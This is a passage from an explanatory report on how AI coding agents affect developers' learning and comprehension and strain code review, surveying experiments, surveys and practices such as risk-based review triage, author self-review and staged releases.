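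The students had also taken a web programming quiz at the start. Among those with the agent, weaker programmers submitted games as accurate as those of stronger programmers but understood their games less well. A teacher or manager could not have told the two groups apart by looking only at the finished games.

### Review habits

Students who reviewed the agent's changes more actively scored higher on the comprehension questions. The six who sometimes let changes through automatically, by sending their next request without responding to the last edit, averaged 61.5%. The seven who sometimes accepted changes one file at a time averaged 77.7%.

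A student could do both, so these groups overlap. The file-by-file reviewers also knew more to begin with, scoring 71% on the programming quiz compared with 60%. In the researchers' regression, each extra point on that quiz was associated with about half a point more comprehension, so this difference would account for about a third of the gap. Careful review may explain some of the rest. The file-by-file reviewers still scored below the chatbot group's average of 84%, which suggests that people learn less about a program by reading changes than by writing it.

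Students who asked for explanations did not show better comprehension in this study. The six who had asked the agent to explain the code averaged 63.5%, compared with 65.4% for those who had pasted in the game's requirements and 74.3% for those who had phrased requests in technical terms, for instance by naming the page element to change. In the Trio experiment, by contrast, the people who questioned the AI about its code scored highest. Both results rest on a handful of people, so neither is good evidence about whether explanations help. Students may also ask for explanations for different reasons, such as curiosity or confusion.

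Students whose main program file was shorter and had fewer comments also tended to understand it better. That file averaged 125 lines for students who used the agent and 83 for those who used the chatbot, partly because the agent users' games did more.

The students judged their own comprehension fairly well: those who said they understood their code generally scored higher on the questions. They still preferred the agent, including most of those who had used only the chatbot. One agent user rarely reviewed the changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". Telling developers that they understand less with an agent may therefore do little to change their behavior, because many already know this.

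### Testing people after the help ends

The quizzes in both experiments came straight after the work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) repeated their quiz two days later. They had 55 computer science students do three short tasks in C, using either ChatGPT or a web search with AI answers removed. ChatGPT users scored 89% on the tasks, compared with 69% for the others, but they remembered less afterwards, scoring 41% on the first quiz compared with 53%. On the second quiz the scores were 39% and 52%, and the gap had not changed significantly.

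This quiz mixed general programming concepts with details of the student's own solutions, so it measured some skill and some comprehension. On the second occasion, 41% of the ChatGPT users couldn't recall a single line they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. The ChatGPT users had also spent less time on the tasks, 16 minutes instead of 24, which may explain some of the difference in recall.

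Other programming trials found no such loss. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) summarises three of them, by Bassner, Kazemitabaar and Lehmann and their respective colleagues. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between people who had used AI and those who had not, once everyone worked without it.

| Trial | Learners | Difference in unaided score |
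|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | −0.74 |
| Bergh and Vassar | 55 students | −0.71, and −0.77 after 48 hours |
| Bassner and colleagues | 275 students | −0.01 with ChatGPT and −0.07 with an AI tutor, neither significant |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 | −0.05, and +0.41 on changing code a week later, of marginal significance |
| Lehmann and colleagues | 107 and 69 students | +0.25 and +0.42, neither significant |

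The trial by Bassner and colleagues is the strongest evidence against a general loss of learning. It had enough students that it would very probably have detected a drop as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found. Students had up to 90 minutes to write a Java program. Those who used AI did better on the program and scored about the same as the others on a supervised test afterwards. The trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues dates from 2023, but it ran for ten sessions, much longer than the others.

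The outcomes may differ because the learners had different goals. Shen and Tamkin told developers to hurry and paid them the same fee however much they learned, while students on a programming course have an exam to pass. The quizzes also differed. A quiz on the details of a task people have just completed will favour those who did more of it by hand, and a general programming test will favour them less.

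### Results from other subjects

Results outside programming are just as mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards, though rule-breaking on that test may account for up to about a fifth of the gain. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, but this difference was only borderline statistically significant.

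Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 trials with students in subjects from medicine to mathematics. On average, AI raised later unaided scores by 0.19 standard deviations. Some trials with large samples still found harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes people solving fraction problems with or without AI. Once the AI was gone, those who had used it solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% for the others, a small but statistically significant difference among 585 people.

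Students can hand in better work with AI without learning more. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proofs in which a randomly chosen half of 153 students got early access to an AI system. Those students handed in better homework but did about as well as their classmates on an exam without AI.

The same AI tool can help or harm learning depending on how people use it, and some of the evidence for this is experimental. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial in which Turkish high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. On the exam, students with the ordinary version scored 0.19 standard deviations below those without AI, while students whose version gave hints instead of answers scored about the same as those without AI. In four of six trials that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same tool, people learned more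 when they had to do more of the thinking.

This supports Shen and Tamkin's idea that the way people use AI matters, which their own six groups were too small to establish. It is less clear that the idea holds for programming. One of the two exceptions was the trial by Bassner and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, in which students with a hint-giving tutor learned no more than those with ordinary ChatGPT. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* nevertheless recommends carefully built tutors. Students may have preferred the tutor for other reasons, but the test scores don't support the claim that it taught them more.

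Teachers may be able to improve on a general rule about hints. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors planned how to use AI in their own courses and explained why they expected it to help. Learning improved in an analysis of 4,768 students, which used only supervised exams taken without AI. Unlike the coding experiments, the trial followed people through ordinary courses with something at stake.

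There is less evidence from work. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that people who had used AI on a workplace-style problem did no worse on follow-up questions without AI, and less educated participants did modestly better. But the questions came immediately and concerned the same problem, so the researchers call the result "carry over" rather than learning.

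### Losing a skill that one already has

All these trials tested people who were learning something. An experienced developer who leaves debugging to an agent could instead lose a skill she already has, and none of the programming trials measured that risk.

The closest evidence comes from medicine. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies at several hospitals. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop is worrying, but comparing two periods can't separate the effect of AI from other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

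Contractor and Reyes, however, cite a study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to recognise what was good in the AI's drafts. If developers are similar, those who learned to program before agents arrived may gain from them in ways that beginners can't.

### What one hour can show

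The coding experiments that found losses lasted about an hour or two, and none followed people for longer than two days. A developer who half-learns Trio in an afternoon may catch up within a week if her job requires it every day, or never catch up if an agent handles every problem with it from then on. The experiments measured the loss from one lesson, so they don't show whether such losses add up over hundreds.

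The experiments also used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, which are all far behind the models of December 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require less from the user. Some of their participants spent several minutes composing a single question, and writing it may have taught them something. A developer who hands a whole task to an agent skips most of that work.

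Better models could also teach better. Claude Code has modes that explain its work or leave parts of it to the user, and ChatGPT has a study mode. The experiments that found losses in learning did not test these modes. Learners also have to choose to turn them on, and many may not, since most of Balepur and colleagues' students preferred the agent even though they understood less with it.

### Whether developers still need these skills

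One student in the web game study asked why anyone should learn such things "when the AI can build it out for you". The question is fair because few programmers today miss being able to check machine code by hand. The experiments also partly support the student's view. With an agent, weak programmers built games as accurate as those of strong ones. The quizzes banned AI, although hardly any developer will have to work without it for long, and some quizzes tested memory of details that an agent can look up in seconds.

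The argument is convincing for syntax, which is why Shen and Tamkin left syntax out of their quiz. It is weaker for debugging. Suppose a developer used to fix 100 bugs a year and an agent now fixes 95 of them. The five left for her are probably the hardest, and she no longer gets practice on the easy ones. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, about one in ten of the bugs had been caught by people but were missed by the best AI reviewer, and those people had learned to find bugs before agents could do it for them.

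Some parts of discernment don't depend on such practice. Someone can learn from reading the contract that the insurer divides by the actual number of days, and from borrowing a book that library members can't renew early. Agents don't take that experience away. The skills at risk are mainly those for checking whether code works and whether people can safely change it later.

To settle this, researchers would have to train one group of beginners with AI and another without it, then have both review an agent's code with AI available, as they would at work. If both groups missed the same number of faults, the student would be right. None of these trials did this. They measured what people can do without AI, which is only a rough guide to how well they can supervise it.

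Developers and their employers have to decide how much debugging practice to preserve before that evidence arrives. A beginner takes years to become good at debugging, while agents improve noticeably within months. Practising wastes some effort if the skill turns out to be unnecessary, but a beginner who skips it can't acquire the skill in the week when something breaks. Her employer faces the same choice when it hires fewer juniors or removes the code reviews they learn from. The precaution that took the least effort in these experiments was to let the AI write the code and then spend a few minutes finding out why it works, but the evidence for it so far comes from only two people who learned Trio.

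## Organising review so that judgment keeps up

Suppose the library's agents keep producing twenty pull requests a week, while the colleague who reviews them still has only three hours. Her team can change which pull requests reach her and what state they arrive in, and can limit the harm when she misses something. It also has to consider who will review them after she leaves.

### A target for output and none for review

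In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. They reached the target in the tenth month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the company's records to examine how review changed over that period. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

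Reviewers coped mostly by approving more changes without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. A manager who tracked only the number of merged pull requests would not have seen these changes.

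The company saw no obvious harm. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and follow-up fixes did not become more common. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the missing comments may never have prevented many problems. Damage may also take longer to appear, and neither measure covers outages or code that has become hard to change.

Public projects may be moving in the other direction. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. But in 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Whether agents' code now gets more or less independent review than people's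 code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

### What reviewers say has changed

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. All worked at one large multinational software company. The paper does not name it, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft. Survey respondents saw different sets of questions, and 322 answered those in the table. The remaining answers were neutral.

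| Since AI-assisted coding arrived | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| My review has shifted toward higher-level concerns, such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| My review interactions with authors feel less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| I spend more effort checking that changes address the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| Code review drains me more than before | 56% | 24% |
| Code review is less valuable for learning new coding approaches | 50% | 28% |
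| Authors discuss design with me in advance less than they used to | 44% | 20% |

Reviewers are therefore doing more validation, some of which used to happen before review. Several interviewees said authors now try out a design by having AI build it, so the reviewer first sees the design as finished code. That can work well if the team is willing to throw the code away.

The survey can't separate two causes of the shift to higher-level concerns. Some interviewees said AI now fixes the small mistakes, which frees them to think about design. Others no longer have time to read every line. Of those who answered a question about reviewing changes less thoroughly than they wanted to, 47% said this happened more often and 19% said it happened less often.

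Among reviewers, 47% said descriptions lacking context had become rarer, while 20% said they had become more common. But 49% said they more often met authors who could not explain or justify their own change, while 26% said they met them less often. Agents writing the descriptions could explain both results.

Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Newman and colleagues checked whether AI review helped, using four measures of how much respondents used or encountered it. None was associated with less difficulty. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to it. The correlation therefore doesn't show that AI review is useless, and 68% of respondents said it made their own reviewing faster. But 82% had already used it, so low adoption can't explain why so many were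 still struggling.

Meta has seen the same pressure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that within a year the amount of code in each human-submitted change rose by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If the two figures cover the same changes, each developer now submits about three times as much code. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't give the size of the fall. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

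### Who bears the cost of a careless pull request

An author using an agent can produce a pull request in minutes, but someone else then has to work out whether it is any good. One reviewer complained that this is unfair "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) quote the complaint in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which reports further answers from the 239 practitioners they surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Of these practitioners, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common, and 26% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem.

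Effort spent on review is hardest to recover in open-source projects, where the maintainer is often a volunteer and the contributor may be a stranger who never returns. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 294 projects in which one-time contributors' merge rate fell about 18% below its expected level as AI-generated contributions grew. They also cite a count showing that 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects had a policy on AI. Most of those policies allow AI help, but 74% require human involvement and 51% require disclosure.

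Most projects would lose little code if they turned casual contributors away. According to an earlier study that Rahman and colleagues cite, these contributors made up nearly half of all contributors to popular projects but supplied under 2% of the commits. But a project that shuts them out may lose the few who would have become maintainers.

When reviewers in the survey suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output and would not stay to maintain it, 56% would ask the newcomer to show an understanding of the change before they would review it. Only 13% would close a pull request because it looked like unmodified AI output. When judging a newcomer's credibility, 82% gave great weight to a professional response to the first feedback, and 23% to an active GitHub profile.

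These conditions return some of the work to the author, but an author can pass the reviewer's questions to the agent and paste back its answers. Some of the people Newman and colleagues interviewed had met authors who did little more than relay comments to an agent. A short conversation would be harder to fake, but it would take more of the reviewer's time.

### Which remedies reviewers favour

Newman and colleagues also asked which changes to working practice had helped. The table gives nine of the fourteen options.

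| Practice | Had used it or seen it used | Put it among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the purpose of a change and the decisions in it | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready, for instance by building successfully, before review | 41% | 15% |
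| The team blocks changes over a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| The team assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The team holds training or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% |
| The team discusses review culture in meetings or messages | 22% | 3% |

These are opinions, and Newman and colleagues warn that practices reported as helpful have not necessarily been shown to work. Both favourites give work to code authors, so reviewers could be expected to like them. The ranking also undervalues rare practices. Only 12% of respondents had seen training sessions, yet 10% put them in their top two, while 22% had seen discussions of review culture and hardly anyone rated them highly.

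The simplest remedy is more time for review. If the library's colleague had four hours a week instead of three, she could review eight pull requests instead of six. Few respondents chose this, perhaps because their employers reward other things. One interviewee mentioned a need "to merge 3 PRs a week", and a developer with that target has a reason to keep her reviews short. He et al. recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output.

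### Smaller changes

When an agent fixes the library's late fee, renames the function and adds a setting for other currencies in one submission, the reviewer has to understand all three changes before she can approve any of them. If the author submits them separately, the reviewer can approve the one-line fix today and reject the currency setting without reading it closely.

Kamalı and colleagues cite studies from before agents arrived in which reviewers of large changes found fewer defects, wrote less useful comments and took longer. Those studies mostly compared changes that happened to be large or small, and large changes may also be more difficult, which could explain some of the difference. The studies are still the best reason to split large changes, especially as 60% of the reviewers Newman and colleagues asked now see oversized changes more often, and only 13% see them less often.

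Splitting a large change can also make the review take longer. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to recall how a part of the system works and then reads ten lines a minute. A 600-line change takes her 70 minutes. Six separate changes of 100 lines take 120 minutes, because she has to refresh her memory six times. She can avoid most of the extra time by reviewing them in one sitting, but then she has to wait for all six. Some faults appear only when the pieces run together, so somebody still has to review the whole.

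### Authors reviewing generated code first

The person who gave the agent its task knows what she wanted, so she can spot a misunderstanding faster than a colleague who has only the pull request. She also has fewer changes to read than a reviewer who receives everyone's.

If authors check their own changes before review, reviewers will probably save a useful but moderate amount of work. Suppose a reviewer gets 20 changes and sends 8 back once each, so she does 28 readings. If authors catch the problems in 4 of those 8 before submitting them, she does 24, a seventh fewer. She would save more if authors also withdrew changes that nobody needed.

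*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Meta built for this purpose. The tool uses a developer's conversation with the agent to infer what she wanted, separately summarises what the code does, and scores the distance between the two from 0 to 100. When the distance is small and the tool finds no risky passages, the developer can declare the change correct and merge it without a colleague's approval.

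Authors who saw the score closed the gap by about 6 points more in their next version than authors who didn't. However, the first group had chosen to use the new interface, so they may already have been more careful. The result is also borderline, because it is statistically significant only in a test that assumes the score can't make things worse.

Maddila and colleagues attribute no defects to changes approved by their own authors. But developers reversed 0.33% of those changes, compared with 0.17% of ordinary ones. The difference could be due to chance, because the paper doesn't give the number of self-approved changes, and a single reversal among 300 would produce that rate. It is too early to call self-approval safe or unsafe.

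Self-review can't replace a second person where the author is the one who is mistaken, as the library's developer was about the three-day reminder.

### Attention sorted by risk

A reviewer who can't read everything should start with the changes most likely to do harm. Meta has a statistical model that scores every change by how likely it is to cause an incident on the live system. Adams and colleagues give the example of a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 changes in 1,000 cause incidents, a reviewer who reads only the 100 flagged changes would read 6 of those 10 and leave the other 4 unread.

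Meta uses these scores to let some changes merge without human review. By default, a change submitted by a person qualifies only if it is among the 5% least risky, though the limit is 50% for some automated sources with clean records. If an AI reviewer is involved, it must also find no sign of risk and rate its confidence at least 8 out of 10. The system had merged more than 331,000 changes when Adams and colleagues wrote. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those it reviewed caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

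Those figures show that the system picks safe changes, as Meta designed it to, but not that automatic review is as good as human review, because people reviewed the riskier changes. To compare the two, Meta would have to send a random sample of the low-risk changes to human reviewers as well and count the faults they caught. A score that predicts incidents also misses faults that never cause one, such as the error in the insurer's refund formula.

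Sorting by risk within a single change is harder. Maddila and colleagues tested a feature that marks the passages most in need of human attention. In about 10% of 208 changes with a known problem, at least one of its top five suggestions marked the right place, compared with 3% for Meta's earlier AI reviewer. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, so a newer model may do better. Wrong suggestions also do some harm, since reviewers in Tufano and colleagues' GPT-4 experiment concentrated on the lines the AI had commented on.

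### Written team knowledge

An interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study blocked a pull request and received a very similar one a month later, because the agent had no record of the first. A human newcomer would probably have remembered it. If the library's developers write "send every email through the shared function" in a file that agents read before each task, the reviewer may never have to make that comment again. AI reviewers can use the same file. Some practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey update the agent's instructions after any comment that led to a meaningful code change.

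Experimental evidence supports part of this. In tests by Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, agents coped well with long lists of simple, explicit instructions. The tests did not measure whether written rules save reviewers time or prevent faults. Newman and colleagues have only reports on those effects, though the reports are favourable.

Somebody has to write the rules and remove them when they no longer apply, and experienced developers can write down only what they realise they know. Agents can also apply the rules too literally. One interviewee described agents that tried to follow decisions "that were never intended to be that strict", which created more friction instead of less.

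### Releases that a team can undo

A team can review some changes less thoroughly if it can limit the damage from a faulty change and reverse the change quickly. Adams and colleagues describe the usual routine at Meta, where engineers release a change in stages, watch for problems and withdraw it if something breaks. Some low-risk changes can merge immediately, and a person reviews them afterwards.

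Suppose the library has 10,000 members and shows its new reservations page to 500 of them first. A fault that affects one member in 100 will hit about five people instead of 100, and one of them will probably complain. A fault that affects one member in 5,000 has a 90% chance of hitting nobody in the first group, so the library would probably release the faulty page to everyone.

Staged release is an old practice that makes obvious sense, but Meta's figures don't separate its effect from that of the other safeguards. It also requires someone to maintain the monitoring and read the results. Review after the merge happens only if someone makes time for it, and a reviewer with a full queue will be tempted to put it off.

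### Tools that prompt active reading

A reviewer can approve a change she hasn't understood, so some designers want the software to make her think first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives examples of "cognitive forcing functions", which require a deliberate judgment where a person might otherwise click through. The reviewer might have to name the failure she expects before seeing the test results, or write down her own answer before seeing the agent's.

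In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), some beginners had to explain AI-written code before they could add it to their program. At first, 72% of them called the requirement annoying or an obstacle. Of those who later repaired a bug in the program, 64% said that having to explain the code was the only reason they knew where to look. That is encouraging, but it is the opinion of people who succeeded. One participant met the requirement with a circular explanation and then failed to fix the bug.

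*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may also learn to get past this review step by entering meaningless text, and that adding it without relaxing an impossible deadline could leave less time for the changes that matter most. A team could limit both problems by requiring the step only for high-risk changes.

Other designs are meant to make code changes easier to understand. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) proposes tools that show risk and confidence for each part of a change. The proposal comes from design work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 professionals, but nobody has yet shown that it helps reviewers catch more faults. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) describes a randomised test of a diagram meant to help developers follow an agent's changes. The test had eight people in each group, so it could detect only a very large benefit.

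### Where the next reviewers will come from

These remedies all depend on people who can recognise a bad change. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, the reviewer usually already knew the code. Developers have mostly got to know code by writing and reviewing it.

People learn somewhat less about code by generating it with an LLM than by writing it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, 2026) reports an experiment in which 35 students, academics and developers worked on code they had written and code they had generated. They solved a comprehension task 20% faster on the code they had written and found 11% more of the alterations hidden in it. These differences are modest, but comprehension was significantly worse among participants who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task.

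Attentive review could make up for some of what developers lose by writing less code themselves. When Newman and colleagues asked whether review had become less valuable for maintaining an understanding of the codebase, 43% agreed and 38% disagreed, which is too close to show a change. The answers about mentoring show a clearer fall in its value for teaching other people. One interviewee said, "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs."

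Rahman and colleagues found that one reason for this is how reviewers decide what they owe an author. Many said they were willing to explain and teach when the author had visibly worked on the change. When code looked like unedited AI output, some now gave shorter feedback with fewer educational comments. A junior developer who relies on an agent may therefore miss both the practice of writing the code and some of the teaching that senior colleagues used to give in review.

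Experienced reviewers are under strain as well. Of the 322 respondents, 53% said they had less patience and focus for review than before, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee said, "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line." In another part of the survey, 46% worried at least half the time that their review was insufficient after relying on AI. These people may be as skilled as before, but they won't catch faults with skills they no longer use.

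A shortage of reviewers would build up slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people at a company know the billing system well enough to review it, that a fifth of them leave each year, and that two juniors become ready each year after two years of learning. The number of reviewers stays at ten. If the company halves its hiring of juniors, nothing changes for two years, because those already in training still qualify. The number of reviewers then falls to nine in the third year and below eight by the end of the fifth. It eventually settles at five, while the amount of code to review may have doubled. If managers hire more juniors once they notice the shortage, those juniors will still need two years before they can review.

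The opposite view is that AI will shorten those two years. A junior can ask an AI to explain an unfamiliar function without waiting for a busy colleague or feeling foolish. Experienced people already use it this way. Of the respondents who described how they used AI for review, 79% used it to understand a change or guide their reading, and interviewees did so most often in parts of the codebase they didn't know. If an agent writes the code, a junior can also work on more parts of a system and see more designs succeed or fail in a year. Authors also seem to take criticism of their code less personally now, which may make it easier to learn from.

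The claim about wider work has some support. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by about 86% among managers, many of whom had shipped little code before, and by about 27% among the most junior grade. But higher output doesn't show that anyone learned more, and the learning experiments gave mixed results on whether people who use AI can do the work without it afterwards. Juniors could get to know a codebase faster but learn to find its faults more slowly.

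It is too early to know how this will turn out for people who have never reviewed code without AI around. Only 209 of the 2,590 people Newman and colleagues surveyed were in that position, and the study provides little evidence on whether they build the same knowledge of a codebase as their older colleagues.

A company can train reviewers deliberately. Practitioners quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) recommend regular code walk-throughs, pairing, mentoring, and sessions in which developers restructure generated code to make sure they understand it. A senior reviewer could also have a junior review a change first, then compare their findings. These recommendations have no tests behind them, and they all take time from experienced reviewers, who already have more changes waiting than they can read.
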